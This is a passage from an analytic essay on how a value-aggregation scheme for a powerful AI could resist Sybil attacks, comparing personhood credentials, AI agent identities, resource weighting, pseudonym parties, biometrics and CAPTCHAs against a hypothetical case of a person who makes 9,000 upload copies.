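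Loss and theft are harder to handle. If the issuer keeps no link between people and their credentials, it does not know which one to cancel when someone loses a phone. If it issues a replacement without cancelling the original, people can collect extra credentials by pretending to lose theirs. Keeping a link solves this but creates a record that thieves or governments may want. Adler and colleagues suggest short expiry dates as a compromise, so that a lost or stolen credential soon stops working.

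They use "person" to mean a human being and take no position on whether future AI systems could be persons. If someone extended the scheme to digital minds, it would treat copies rather arbitrarily. If the copier enrolled first and then shared the private key with every copy, all 9,001 would produce the same nullifier and count as one user. If the copies enrolled separately, each with a new key, they would count as 9,001. The issuer would have to choose one of these results in its enrolment rules, and the cryptography would enforce either.

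Governments have since started to build something close to the foundation of such a system. Every EU member state must provide a free digital identity wallet by December 2026, and the identification data in it must be unique within that state. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) proposes using these wallets to let people into websites anonymously. An issuer would check a person's wallet and sign a limited batch of tokens without seeing them, and the person would use one token for each session on a site. In a given period, nobody could open more sessions on a site than the combined quotas of the issuers it accepts, so the limit would be 30 if the site accepted three issuers that each signed ten tokens per person.

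That limit depends on honest issuers and on each person having only one pseudonym with each issuer. Current wallets do not enforce the second condition. A user can hold several pseudonyms with the same issuer, or delete one and create another, and get a new batch with each. Even if the state has listed everyone exactly once, a website therefore cannot be sure that it is counting each person only once.

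Porcelli also concedes that the system cannot distinguish a token someone has rented out from one they have lent to their own software. Renting would matter less for CEV, provided the AI extrapolates the wishes of the person the certificate was issued to rather than those of whoever holds it.

### Certifying AI agents

A growing number of schemes give identities to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) reviewed about 80 sources on these schemes in *AI Identity*. The most mature certificates identify a running process. Before issuing one, a server checks details such as which software the process is running and under which account, so thousands of processes with the same configuration can each obtain a valid certificate. Anyone with a model's weights can start more processes, and Otsuka and colleagues conclude that nobody can ensure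 an instance is unique without tying it to particular hardware.

Other proposals define more carefully what they identify. The draft standard *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) distinguishes an agent's model from a running instance of the agent, and defines a delegation chain back to the original user. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) points out that two agents from the same release have the same weight fingerprint, so the fingerprint can only be a partial identifier. The paper defines a full identifier as one that takes a different value for every distinct AI entity in its domain. Like Douceur's model, this definition starts with a set of entities that somebody has already told apart.

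In practice, designers often avoid the problem by tracing agents to the people behind them. When security researchers did this for Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, they could establish only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents, or roughly one for every 88 (*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, 2026). Industry is moving the same way. *Agents are going rogue, and it's up to the identity sector* (McConvey, 2026) describes identity organisations adding layers of human approval to what agents do. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) reports that World, a company that certifies people by scanning their irises, has begun offering banks proof-of-human tools that also cover AI agents.

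This works well for software that acts on somebody's behalf, but an upload need not be anyone's agent. Tracing the 9,000 copies to a principal would lead to the copier, which helps a drafter who wants to limit the copies' weight. But the 100 single uploads would trace back to people whose bodies have died, so a system that accepted only agents with a living principal would exclude those uploads.

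Nobody has yet produced a certificate that would let AI systems vote as separate members. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) lists this as an open problem, because proofs of personhood rely on human bodies or relationships and a developer can duplicate an AI for almost nothing. It suggests basing uniqueness on model fingerprints, statements from operators or deposits of money. These would count different things, since every copy of a model might share one fingerprint, an operator could vouch for any number of agents, and deposits would favour whoever had the most money.

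### The AI as certifier

An AI that could carry out CEV would be a far better certifier than any passport office. It would spot forged records while modelling minds, and it could examine all the candidates at once, which removes the timing problems in Lemmas 2 and 4. Douceur's difficulties arise because entities have no direct knowledge of one another. The AI would get that knowledge by inspecting the candidates, so it would not need puzzles or others to vouch for them. The same inspection could show whether a digital mind was running or stored, and how far two copies had diverged.

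Suppose the AI inspects the register and makes no mistakes. It strikes out the 900 forgeries, which had been diluting the share of every member with a mind. The copier's line then rises from 81.8% to 89.1%, while the other 999 living humans together rise only from 9.1% to 9.9%.

This assumes that someone other than the copier controlled the forged records. If the copier controlled them, it held 9,901 of 11,000 units before the inspection, and removing the forged records lowers its share from 90.0% to 89.1%. Either way, the copier can still outvote everyone else eight to one after the inspection.

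The AI could do better only if its instructions told it to count something other than minds. With the same perfect knowledge of the register, it would reach very different results under different criteria:

| What the AI counts as one member | Members | Share of the copier's line | Who has no separate place |
|---|---|---|---|
| A running mind | 10,100 | 89.1% | Nobody with a running mind |
| A living human body | 1,000 | 0.1% | The copies and the single uploads |
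| An original person | 1,100 | 0.09% | The copies, as individuals |

The AI could not determine which row to use through further inspection. Even if it knew every memory that two copies share, it would still need to be told whether sharing them makes the copies one member or two, because a certifier can only apply a criterion of distinctness that it has been given.

Even if a superintelligence worked out the criterion, the drafter would still have to decide how much weight each person gets. The superintelligence could perhaps discover whether two copies are the same person, if there is a fact of the matter, but that would not settle the weights, and neither does equal moral status. Asking which criterion people would endorse on reflection does not help either, because if the AI asked every running mind, the copier's line would supply 89.1% of the answers.

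### Capture and omission

A certifier meant to keep out false members could also admit them. Adler and colleagues warn that an issuer might create fraudulent credentials for its own use, or become less trustworthy as its staff change. An outsider may also break in. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) notes that IDs for agents can be stolen and that those that rely on certificate authorities inherit the authorities' security weaknesses. In a register of 1,100 original persons, whoever controlled the certifier could gain a majority by issuing 1,101 false certificates, without scanning any brains.

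Whoever captures an authority can also use it to exclude people. A hostile government might withhold credentials from dissidents, and Porcelli acknowledges that a state could stop someone from getting new tokens by revoking their identification data. Private certifiers offer limited protection because many rely on state-issued documents. The essay *who watches the watchmen* raises the question "Who verifies the verifier?" and notes that most such systems borrow their legitimacy from central institutions.

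Adler and colleagues would respond by having several issuers, so that people who distrusted one could go to another and no single institution could shut them out. But a person might then collect a credential from each. This is tolerable for a website, since three accounts per person do far less damage than thousands. It is much worse for a value target, because someone with three credentials would have three times the weight of someone with one. The issuers could compare their lists to remove duplicates, but whoever controlled the shared list would then become a central authority.

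A better arrangement for a value target would be to keep one register and have several certifiers examine every entry. If any one certifier could admit a member, an attacker who captured one could add forgeries, and if all of them had to agree, that attacker could exclude people instead. If admission required three out of five, the attacker would have to capture three to do either. Several independently built AIs could serve as the certifiers, but they would all make the same mistake if they used the same bad definition of a member. The most effective way to capture AI certifiers is therefore to change that definition, and the whole world should be able to read it before the AIs apply it.

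Honest certifiers will miss people as well. About 850 million people have no official identity document, according to figures Adler and colleagues cite. An AI could count people without passports, but only if it knew they existed, and it might overlook an upload on a private server whose owner kept quiet about it. Missing one of the 9,000 copies would hardly change the line's share, since the others would still want much the same things. Missing an upload with no copies would matter more, because nobody else on the register would represent that person's wishes.

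Appeals can correct some of these mistakes. A website can restore a wrongly cancelled account at any time, but a powerful AI may make irreversible choices before anyone notices that a member is missing, so the appeal period has to come before the AI acts. Others must also be able to appeal on a missing member's behalf, because a stored mind cannot file a complaint and an uncontacted tribe will not know the register exists.

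## Weighting members by computing power, money or time

A certifier needs a definition of one member before it can count members. Resource weighting seems to avoid this requirement, because influence depends on how much of the resource someone holds and nobody needs to know how many holders there are. Bitcoin and most other cryptocurrencies use resource weighting to resist Sybil attacks, and readers of Wei Dai's story about Dr. Evil proposed versions of it for minds.

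### Why splitting gains nothing

A cryptocurrency has no central bank, so its users have to agree on which payments have taken place. Anyone can join under any number of names, so they can't settle this by giving each name one vote. Satoshi Nakamoto's Bitcoin paper (2008) points out that anyone able to obtain many internet addresses could subvert "one-IP-address-one-vote". Nakamoto's alternative, proof of work, is "essentially one-CPU-one-vote".

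Under proof of work, computers called miners compete to solve a puzzle. A miner combines recent payments with an arbitrary number and runs the result through a hash function, which turns any input into a random-looking string of bits. It keeps changing the number until the string starts with enough zeros. Each extra zero doubles the guesses a miner should expect to make, but anyone can check a solution with one calculation. The winner adds the payments to the shared record and collects a reward. A miner's chance of winning equals its share of all guesses, so using a hundred names doesn't help, because it doesn't make the miner's machine guess faster.

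Proof of stake weights members by money instead of guesses. *Algorand*, by Gilad, Hemo and colleagues, describes a currency that picks a random committee for each step of a decision and weights users by their account balances. Each unit of currency is in effect a lottery ticket, so someone with 100 units has the same chance of winning any given number of seats whether the units sit in one account or ten. This is because ten small draws at the same odds add up to one large draw. The Algorand forum thread *VRF and Binomial splits* discusses the equation behind this.

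Both methods are split-neutral, meaning that dividing one holding among several identities leaves its total weight unchanged. The proof takes one line. If someone owns *h* units out of a total of *H* and divides them into *h*₁, *h*₂, …, *h*ₘ, the combined weight is

*h*₁/*H* + *h*₂/*H* + … + *h*ₘ/*H* = (*h*₁ + *h*₂ + … + *h*ₘ)/*H* = *h*/*H*.

Douceur's attacker has fifty times the resources of the weakest participant. Weighting by resources gives the attacker fifty times that participant's influence from the start, but creating extra identities doesn't increase it.

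Splitting can still help someone escape punishment. Some proof-of-stake currencies confiscate the money of a user caught cheating, and Gilad and colleagues note that attackers may spread their money over several accounts to lose less. If a membership rule includes a penalty, the penalty has to apply to the holder under every name they use.

### Why charging for each name is weaker

A simpler defence is to keep one vote per name and charge for each name. Margolin and Levine, who co-wrote the survey of Sybil defences, modelled the cost of attacking such a system. An attack is worthwhile when the value of the attacker's goal, divided by the price of a name, exceeds a threshold that depends on the system. If the goal is a majority in a headcount, the threshold is roughly the number of other members.

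To outvote the world's 8.2 billion people, an attacker needs about 8.2 billion false names. At 50 cents each, the price the broadband industry paid for fake comments, they would cost $4.1 billion, which is very cheap for control of a superintelligence. A fee of $1,000 per name would raise the cost to $8.2 trillion, but everyone else would have to pay it too, and many people can't. Margolin and Levine recommend a recurring fee, which suits a network where the attacker has to keep the false names active. But if an AI counted its members only once, the attacker would pay only once for each name.

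If a fee is the only deterrent, each extra name still adds weight, so the fee has to exceed what that weight is worth to the richest attacker. Under a split-neutral rule, an extra name adds no weight, so even a tiny fee makes it a waste of money.

### Why the weights have to be proportional

A drafter who weights people by the square root of what they own, so that someone with fifty times the resources gets less than fifty times the influence, gives them a reason to split their resources among several accounts. *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards* (Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden, 2019) shows this for miners' computing power. It calls a rule Sybil-proof if no miner can gain by such splitting, and it shows that the square-root rule is not Sybil-proof.

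Square-root weighting can fail badly in the test case if one member registers under many names. Suppose there are 20,000 units of computing hardware, each able to run one mind at human speed. The copier owns 9,000, each of the 100 single uploads owns one, and the other 999 living humans own the remaining 10,900 in equal parts. Under square-root weighting, the copier starts with 2.7% of the total weight. If it then registers each of its 9,000 units under a separate name, its share rises to 72.6%.

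Squaring the holdings has the opposite fault, because it discourages splitting but rewards merging. The copier would have 99.9% of the weight, and the other 999 living humans could bring this down to about 41% by registering everything they own under one name. Chen and colleagues prove that if miners care only about their average reward, the proportional rule is the only one that treats all miners alike, never charges them, pays out the full reward, and gives them no reason to split or pool. If the system may hold back part of the reward, a few more rules qualify under a slightly stricter condition on pooling, but they all still pay miners in proportion to their computing power.

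The theorem assumes that people don't mind risk, but miners do. Bitcoin gives each reward to a single winner, and a small miner might wait twenty years for a first reward, so miners join pools and share the proceeds. Chen and colleagues show that dividing every reward in proportion to computing power would remove this reason to pool. A drafter should likewise treat weights as fixed shares rather than as odds in a lottery to decide who governs, because a lottery would give small members a reason to merge into blocs beforehand.

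### Four ways to weigh minds

**Hardware owned** is the closest equivalent of proof of stake. Dr. Evil's trillion archived copies would add nothing to his weight, since they sit on storage he already owns, and neither would copies running at a hundredth of human speed. In the test case, the copier has 9,000 of 20,000 units, or 45%, with or without copies. Even if the copier gave each copy the machine it runs on, their combined weight would stay the same.

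Weighting by ownership stops people from gaining weight by adding names, but they could still gain it by making copies that earn money to buy more hardware. Shulman and Bostrom observe that people can build hardware quickly for as long as its output covers its cost. If every copy earned enough in a year to buy the copier one more unit, and nobody else bought any, the copier would own 18,000 of 29,000 units, or 62%.

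Weighting by **computation used** is closer to proof of work. Stored copies get no weight because they aren't running, and a copy running at a hundredth of human speed gets a hundredth of the weight. The drafter also has to decide how much computation a living brain counts as. If it counts as one unit, the copier's line uses 9,001 of the 10,100 units that support minds, or 89.1%. A headcount of running minds gives the same result, because everybody in the test case thinks at the same speed. The copier could run 900 copies at ten times human speed instead and keep the same share. This rule also encourages waste, because a mind whose software did every calculation twice would count double.

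In reply to Wei Dai, one reader suggested weighting people by expected future computation, or how many processor cycles they are likely to use. The reader worried that a huge population of very slow emulations could otherwise outweigh a smaller population living at human speed, even if nobody was cheating. The reader admitted that people who could afford more computing power would still have an advantage, but thought it would be smaller.

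This may be too optimistic, because digital minds could last much longer than human bodies. If living humans have 40 years left and digital minds can expect 400 at human speed, the copier's line gets 97.8% of the weight. An archived copy would also count if someone was likely to run it later. The forecast is also circular, since the AI's decisions will largely determine who gets computing power. If the AI predicts that the copier will receive half of it and therefore gives the copier half the weight, the prediction may come true as a result, and a prediction of one-tenth might come true just as easily.

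The rule would be cruel to anyone with a short life ahead, including digital minds facing erasure, who would have the least say in whether they should be erased. Shulman and Bostrom warn that economic pressure could lead owners to frequently erase "obsolete" digital minds and run newer ones on the same machines.

**Hours of unique experience**, another suggestion from the replies, counts shared memories once and then adds whatever each copy has lived through separately. This is the best of the four against Dr. Evil. If his machines could run 300 uploads at human speed for the whole week he has, the uploads would live through about 50,000 hours in total, or less than six years. Humanity has lived roughly 250 billion years, if the average person is about 30. His machines would need more than 6,000 years to give a trillion copies even one minute each. He could insert false memories, but an AI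 able to model minds could probably tell that nobody had lived them.

Suppose everyone in the test case is 40, counting an upload's earlier life in a body. The copier has 40 years of experience and each copy adds one year, so the copier's line has 9,040 of the 53,000 years on the register, or 17.1%. But its share keeps growing, at a rate that depends on how fast the copies run. The line would reach a majority about five and a half years after the copying, or in under six months if the copies ran at ten times human speed.

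Counting hours lived also gives an 80-year-old sixteen times the weight of a five-year-old, though the child will probably live longer in the future that the AI shapes. One advantage of this method is that a person who survives only as a stored file keeps the weight of the life they have already lived.

| Weight given by | What an archived copy adds | Share of the copier's line | Share of each single upload |
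|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware owned | Nothing | 45.0% | 0.005% |
| Computation used | Nothing | 89.1% | 0.010% |
| Expected future computation | Whatever it is likely to use later | 97.8% | 0.011% |
| Hours of unique experience | Any hours it lived apart | 17.1% | 0.075% |

All four rules give the forged records no weight, because a forged record has no hardware, computation or experience of its own. A drafter worried only about forgery could use any of them.

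### Copies that do their own work

Proof of work defeats an ordinary Sybil attack because false participants can't do any work. One machine using 9,000 names still solves puzzles at the speed of one machine. But a digital mind has to compute to run, so each running copy does real work and passes the test without cheating. If all 9,000 copies had to solve puzzles at the same moment, they would do the work of 9,000 machines. Two rules in the table, computation used and expected future computation, therefore give the copier's line more than the 81.8% share it had in the original headcount.

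Weighting by ownership avoids this by ignoring the copies, which wrongs them in a different way. They may be 9,000 persons, but the copier holds all of the line's weight and the machines that keep them alive. A copy who came to disagree with the copier would have no weight of her own to use against the copier's plans.

Weight also serves a different purpose in a cryptocurrency than in a value target. Gilad and colleagues need honest users to hold more than two-thirds of the money, and they think this is reasonable because an attacker would have to invest heavily to break that condition. Honest users will agree about whether somebody has already spent a coin, so it hardly matters if most are rich. Honest members of a value target have no such fact to confirm. A rich member who sincerely wants an unusual future isn't breaking any rule, and extra weight makes that future more likely.

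### The objection from wealth

If weight depends on ownership of computing power, the copier has 9,000 times the weight of a single upload, whether or not it makes copies. Copying therefore doesn't change the result, but the copier gets 45% of the total weight because it is rich. It could get a majority by buying another 1,001 units from other people. Weighting by money would have the same effect, except that the copier wouldn't need to convert money into machines first.

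In *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy*, Ford (2020) groups proof of work, proof of stake and similar methods as "proof of investment" and rejects them as a basis for democracy because they are closer to "one dollar, one vote" than to one person, one vote. Bitcoin's history also suggests that influence allocated this way won't stay spread out. Anyone can mine in principle, but specialised chips and cheap electricity have given a few miners most of the mining power, and nearly anyone else would spend more on equipment and electricity than they could earn.

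Digital minds could make this worse. Shulman and Bostrom consider an economy in which people keep making minds and hardware until a mind's wages barely cover the cost of running it. Workers in that economy could never save enough to buy a larger share, while the owners of the machines might keep accumulating weight. Wages could also fall below what a human needs to survive, so a human with no property would risk starving as well as having no say.

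Equal weight in CEV was meant to be a rule that everyone could accept without first knowing who they were. Someone who didn't know whether they would be the copier or one of the single uploads would hardly choose a rule that favoured one over the other by 9,000 to one. If fairness is the reason for including everyone in the extrapolation base, it is also a strong reason not to weight them by wealth.

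### Weighting by power to keep the peace

The best defence of unequal weights is that they might prevent a war over the AI. The commenter on Arbital who questioned equal weighting suggests starting from the goal of avoiding conflict, and the natural rule would then be to give each person enough influence that they have no reason to break the agreement. The commenter compares equal weighting to a new world dictator who redistributes everything equally. People could fairly object to that, though they could also fairly object if the dictator left the distribution of wealth unchanged.

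Shulman and Bostrom also note that powerful parties who could do well without an agreement may not accept a rule that gives everyone an equal say. Weights based on bargaining power would solve this and would stop a population of digital minds from claiming more than it could bargain for, but Shulman and Bostrom think they come "perilously close to 'might makes right'". Such weights also give no guidance to parties who want to help the vulnerable regardless of what the vulnerable can offer in return.

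Even if bargaining power is the right standard, ownership is a poor measure of it. A general with no data centre may be able to stop a project that a billionaire could not. Bargaining power depends on how much each party could expect to get by refusing to cooperate, and the copier would lose a good deal in a fight.

Peace may also be easier to keep if the AI makes everyone much richer. Suppose it could multiply the 20,000 units by a thousand. An equal share for each of the 1,100 original people would then be about 18,000 units, twice what the copier owns now. A copier who only wanted to live well would have little reason to fight for more.

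The commenter accepts this reply for people who want happy, normal lives, but notes that many people also care about what happens to the rest of the world. Those wishes conflict no matter how large the total grows. A zealot who wants everyone to follow one creed won't accept twice as much hardware instead. The argument from peace is therefore strongest for the people who are most dangerous to give extra weight to.

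### A veto weighted by contribution

Yudkowsky has proposed a narrower use for unequal weights, to address what Arbital calls the "selfish bastards" problem. Suppose that 90% of people, even after extrapolation, would happily allow others to create artificial people and hurt them. To guard against this, the AI would first work out what people want, weighting everyone equally. It would then extrapolate the project's contributors, weighted by how much they did or could reasonably have expected to achieve, and let them approve or reject the first result but not edit it.

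If the contributors rejected the first result, the AI would extrapolate everyone again, leaving out any part of a person's reasoning that would lead that person to ignore other people's wishes and welfare if given the power. The contributors would then vote on this second result, and if they rejected it too, the AI would shut down safely.

A copier can create the situation this check was designed for, since 89.1% of the running minds in the test case belong to one line. Weighting by contribution is split-neutral, so the copier couldn't get a larger share of the veto by registering more names, although copies that really worked on the project would get a larger share. The second extrapolation would work well against Dr. Evil, because it would exclude the wishes of anyone who would ignore everyone else if he had the power. It would work less well against a zealot who sincerely believed that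 the creed was good for everyone else. The contributors could still reject the zealot's future, but this would get them at most a safe shutdown and another attempt.

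## Proving that each member is a unique human being

Unlike resource weighting, proof of personhood aims to give each living human one credential, however rich or poor. According to *who watches the watchmen*, designers look for a task that people can easily do once but find hard to do twice, and that machines find hard to do at all. Copying defeats the requirement that the task be hard to do twice, because each of 9,000 copies only has to do it once.

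Ford judges such systems by four criteria:

- **Inclusive:** nearly anyone can join, whatever their nationality, wealth or education.
- **Equal:** each person has one vote and can't buy more.
- **Secure:** the system keeps out false participants and protects real ones from theft.
- **Private:** people can take part without surveillance, bribery or threats.

Ford concludes that only in-person gatherings could meet all four criteria. Biometric systems fail on privacy, and online checks in small groups fail on equality. Vouching does worst, because it fails three of the criteria and Ford doubts that it meets the fourth, equality. Ford calls this analysis subjective, and he helped invent the gatherings he rates highest, but his objections to the other methods are mostly sound.

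### Gathering everyone at the same moment

Ford's "pseudonym party" counts people by relying on the fact that a person can be in only one room at a time, however many names they use. *Proof-of-Personhood*, by Borge, Kokoris-Kogias and colleagues, describes the steps. Organisers announce a place, a date and a deadline, and each attendee brings a cryptographic key made for that party. At the deadline the organisers close the doors, after which people may leave but not enter. The attendees then file past the organisers, who record one key per person, mark each person with an ink stamp and send them into a second room. Observers film the whole event, but attendees can wear masks because nobody needs to know who they are.

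Afterwards the organisers publish the list of keys, and anyone can compare the number of keys with the number of people in the film. Each key serves as a token until it expires and, like a personhood credential, lets a website detect repeat use without identifying the owner. Attendees must trust that at least one organiser and one of the organisers' servers are honest, but they don't need to know which.

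To count a whole country or the whole world, many towns would hold parties with the same deadline. A single worldwide deadline would fall in the middle of the night somewhere, so Ford considers dividing the world into three zones and accepting that a few determined people near the borders will collect two tokens. A more serious risk is that corrupt organisers could invent a party and fake the film. To guard against this, Ford would secretly choose volunteers by lottery and send them to watch parties in other towns.

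Pseudonym parties leave out anyone who can't attend, including prisoners and people who have to work at the time. Ford suggests that workers could wear trackers to prove that they weren't at a party elsewhere. Nothing similar would help an uncontacted tribe, whose members belong in Yudkowsky's extrapolation base.

The method has also been tried much less than the ones Ford criticises, though his argument for preferring it is strong. Researchers at EPFL, a Swiss university, held their first test party in November 2017 and their fourteenth a year later, and then ran one every two weeks on their campus, according to EPFL DEDIS's *Towards a People-Centric Digital World* (2018).

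A party can't count uploads this way, because a digital mind has no body that has to be in one place. Ford expects parties to stay secure until convincing humanoid robots or artificially grown clones are easy to obtain. If organisers agreed to admit uploads, the robots wouldn't need to be convincing. The copier could rent 9,000 of them for an afternoon and send a copy in each. The party would then count robots, which is another form of resource weighting. To avoid this, the organisers would have to admit only biological bodies, which would exclude the 100 single uploads along with the copies.

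Ford's protection against bribery depends on the human body too. An attacker could pay people to attend and hand over their tokens, so Ford would give each attendee a moment alone in a booth that prints one real token and several fakes. Only the attendee knows which is real, so a buyer can't tell what they have bought. This assumes the buyer can't find out what the attendee knows. But a buyer who copied an upload just after it left the booth could question the copy, and try again with a new copy if the first refused to answer.

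### How small groups let an attacker's share creep up

Some schemes replace the large hall with many small meetings held at the same time. Encointer has people meet in groups of about four, and Pseudonym Pairs has them check each other in pairs by video. Ford argues that an attacker can gradually take over any such scheme.

First, no scheme can require perfect attendance. If members have to attend only half of their meetings, an attacker can hire one person to maintain two false identities. Second, the scheme assigns identities to meetings at random, so it will sometimes put two of the attacker's identities in the same meeting. The attacker can then use each identity to confirm the other's attendance without anyone turning up.

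If false identities make up a share *s* of all identities and members meet in pairs, a false identity meets an honest member with probability 1 − *s*. It needs a hired person only for those meetings, and it can miss half of them. The attacker therefore needs roughly ½(1 − *s*) hired people per false identity, so each identity becomes cheaper to maintain as the attacker's share grows. At a 10% share, the attacker needs 45 people for every 100 identities. If each identity earns an income, as in several of these schemes, the attacker can pay those 45 people well and still have money left to create more identities.

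The number of people the attacker must hire also has a ceiling. With *H* honest identities and *F* false ones, the attacker needs about ½*FH*/(*F* + *H*) hired people, which is always less than half of *H*. If there were 1,000 honest members, the attacker could maintain 111 false identities with 50 hired people, or 9,000 with 450. Larger groups slow the attack. In a group of four, if 10% of all identities are false, a given false identity has only about a one in a thousand chance of meeting three other false ones. But Ford points out that the attacker still has an advantage, which can grow unless honest members join faster than the attacker can add identities.

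A pseudonym party avoids this because it doesn't assign identities to meetings. An attacker can still hire people to attend, but every token requires one real person in the hall.

The copier in the test case wouldn't need to hire anyone, because the copies could attend online meetings themselves and approve the forged records. If the copier controls all 900 forged records, each one has a 90% chance of meeting a partner the copier controls. In a group of four, there is a 73% chance that the copier controls all three partners. If a record had to pass only half of its meetings, nearly every forgery would survive.

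### Scanning bodies

Biometric enrolment relies on a permanent record of the body instead of a shared deadline. World ID, the best-known scheme, uses a device called the Orb to scan a person's irises and convert the pattern into a code. In its release *The New World ID* (2026), Worldcoin Foundation promises that people can privately prove they are real and unique humans. Companies have started to rely on this proof. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) describes plans to check participants in Zoom calls, users of the dating app Tinder and buyers of concert tickets.

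Enrolment is growing but still tiny compared with the world's population. World had 10 million verified users in January 2025, according to Biometric Update's *World Network reaches 10 million ‘verified humans’ amid continued legal blocks*. By July 2026, World Foundation (2026) reported more than 39 million members, but the Orb had verified only a little over 18 million of them. Those 18 million are about 0.2% of humanity, so two of the 1,000 living humans in the test case might have a credential. At the average pace between those two dates, World would need about 1,500 years to scan everyone alive today. InternetUA's *Точна причина невідома* (2026) reports that the company originally planned to verify a billion people, and suggests that growth has been slow because people have to visit an Orb in person and may not want to hand over biometric data.

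Governments have also slowed World's iris-scanning scheme. Biometric Update's *World shifts from crypto identity experiment to enterprise proof of humanity* lists regulatory pushback in Spain, Germany, Brazil, Hong Kong, Portugal, Kenya and South Korea. Their concern is reasonable because people can't change their irises if the data leaks. But if an AI took its list of members from such a scheme, a privacy regulator who banned scanning could unintentionally exclude a whole country from the value target.

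Even a universal scheme would make many mistakes, because it has to compare every person with every other. Among *n* people there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. For 8 billion people, that is about 3.2 × 10¹⁹. Suppose the scanner is so accurate that two strangers match only once in a trillion (10¹²) comparisons. Then

3.2 × 10¹⁹ ÷ 10¹² = 3.2 × 10⁷,

so about 32 million pairs of strangers would match by mistake. If the scheme turned away the second person in each pair, it would exclude roughly 32 million people, or 0.4% of humanity, for trying to enrol twice when they had not. To expect less than one such mistake, it would need a false match rate below one in 3.2 × 10¹⁹.

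A false-match rate of one in a trillion is a generous assumption. Ford gives rates of between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 for a single biometric. At the better of these rates, a newcomer to a database of a billion people would match about 10,000 strangers. Aadhaar, India's identity programme, uses ten fingerprints and two irises per person because it has enrolled more than a billion people. Combining biometrics reduces false matches, but many can remain. *UniqueID* (Hajialikhani and Jahanara, 2018), a design for a worldwide register, estimates that four unrelated biometrics would be enough for 100 million people. If each had the 1% error rate that the paper mentions and a match required all four, strangers would match once in 100 million comparisons. Comparing all 100 million people with one another would then produce about 50 million false matches. The paper notes that more accurate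 biometrics exist, and a register of that size would need them.

A scheme can reduce false matches by requiring a closer resemblance before it treats two records as the same person, but this makes it easier for cheats to register twice, because they only have to look different from their own earlier record. Ford adds that an attacker who controls a scanner could register invented irises and fingerprints that belong to nobody. An AI that could inspect people directly would avoid most of these errors, but it would still need a way to handle minds that lack the physical features these schemes check, such as eyes.

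Hajialikhani and Jahanara come close to this problem when they ask whether a strong AI could count as human and what makes someone the same person over time. For the first question, they appeal to a general consensus that humans have certain bodily features and mental abilities. For the second, they consider biometrics, memory and recognition by other people. They choose biometrics, but admit they have no fundamental philosophical reason for looking to such properties.

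The choice between checking someone's iris, testing their memory and asking their friends hardly matters for ordinary humans, because all three usually give the same answer. They give different results for a copy made by scanning a person. The copy has no iris to check. It remembers the original person's whole life up to the scan, so a memory test would identify every copy as that person. Friends who have known a copy for the past year might say it is somebody new.

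Suppose an upload could enrol under its original's iris code. All 9,000 copies would then match the original's record, and the scheme would treat them all as one person. That may be right, but the match doesn't justify it, because the codes would still match if the copies had lived apart for a century and come to dislike one another. The scheme also wouldn't determine which of the 9,001 controlled their only credential.

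### Tests that only humans were meant to pass

Websites have long used CAPTCHAs, small puzzles that are easy for humans but hard for machines, to keep out software. Idena, a cryptocurrency network launched in August 2019, made such puzzles the basis of membership. Each puzzle, called a flip, shows the same four pictures in two orders, only one of which tells a sensible story, such as someone mixing flour into dough and frying pancakes. All members have to solve six flips in two minutes, at the same time, and repeat this every one to three weeks (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman 2024, *Compressed to 0*). An unusually quick person might manage two accounts, or very rarely three.

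The flips kept bots out until at least May 2022, but AI has since become much better at them. In *FLIP Reasoning Challenge* (2025), Plesner, Kuzhagaliyev and Wattenhofer found that human users answered 95.3% of flips correctly. The best single model reached 77.9%, and combining the answers of 15 models raised this to 85.2%. Idena requires only 75% for "verified" status, which comes with a vote, so an AI that could maintain the single model's average would have qualified. The tested models included GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are now long out of date. Plesner and other colleagues showed in 2024 that machines could solve Google's reCAPTCHAv2 every time.

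Designers have responded with harder puzzles that require people to drag, rotate or otherwise manipulate objects on screen. In *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (2026), humans passed 98.8% of the time, while the puzzles held off agents built on models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The agents often looked at the right part of the screen but took the wrong action, such as clicking "submit" instead of dragging a piece. *HLL* (2026) tested eight leading agents on interactive puzzles. They did worse on cluttered pages, and worse still when they had to show a believable series of actions as well as the right answer. Newer models have since replaced the models tested in *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs*, and agents' difficulty with on-screen actions is a poor long-term basis for deciding who is human.

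An upload could pass even a test that stopped every AI built from scratch, because a faithful emulation of a human brain understands stories about pancakes as the original person did and has the same practice with a mouse. The 9,000 copies would all pass honestly at the same moment, and so would the 100 single uploads. If the 900 forged records failed, the copier's line would again have 89.1% of the members. A copy running at ten times human speed would experience the two minutes as twenty, which is long enough to pass under about ten names.

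Such tests also exclude some humans. Babies and people who can't see the pictures can't solve a flip. Ford's inclusion criterion rules out puzzles for this reason, and Yudkowsky's base explicitly includes small children.

### Paying people to be counted

Idena's puzzles couldn't stop operators from recruiting people to take the tests and controlling the resulting accounts. Ohlhaver and colleagues, who include one of Idena's founders, describe this failure and call the recruits "puppets". Some puppets never knew that their accounts had secret keys, while others knew but didn't understand what the keys were for. One Indonesian operator had more than 1,400 paid accounts. By May 2022, 23 operators controlled about 40% of all accounts and almost half of the network's rewards, and the three largest controlled about 19% of accounts.

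The business was profitable because the rewards were large compared with local wages. An account typically earned $14 a round for perhaps 15 minutes of work. The median hourly wage was about $0.72 in Indonesia and $2.18 in Russia, two countries where Ohlhaver and colleagues confirmed the practice.

Idena tried to stop people from selling their accounts by locking away a fifth of everything an account earned. Anyone who knew the account's key, including the seller, could withdraw this money, which cancelled the account's membership, so a buyer could never be sure of keeping the account. This deterred sales, but operators got around it by paying the same people to come back for every round. Some members shared their keys willingly because an operator could run their accounts more efficiently. Nobody could distinguish these arrangements from exploitation using the public record of payments.

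Ohlhaver and colleagues call this a "de facto" Sybil attack, since every account belonged to a real human but a few people controlled many of the accounts. As with rented tokens, holding the puppets' keys would gain an operator little under CEV. To capture the result, the operator would need members who already shared their views about how the future should go. Recruiting such members with wages would be slow and unreliable, but copying oneself would produce them immediately.

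### Vouching and networks of friends

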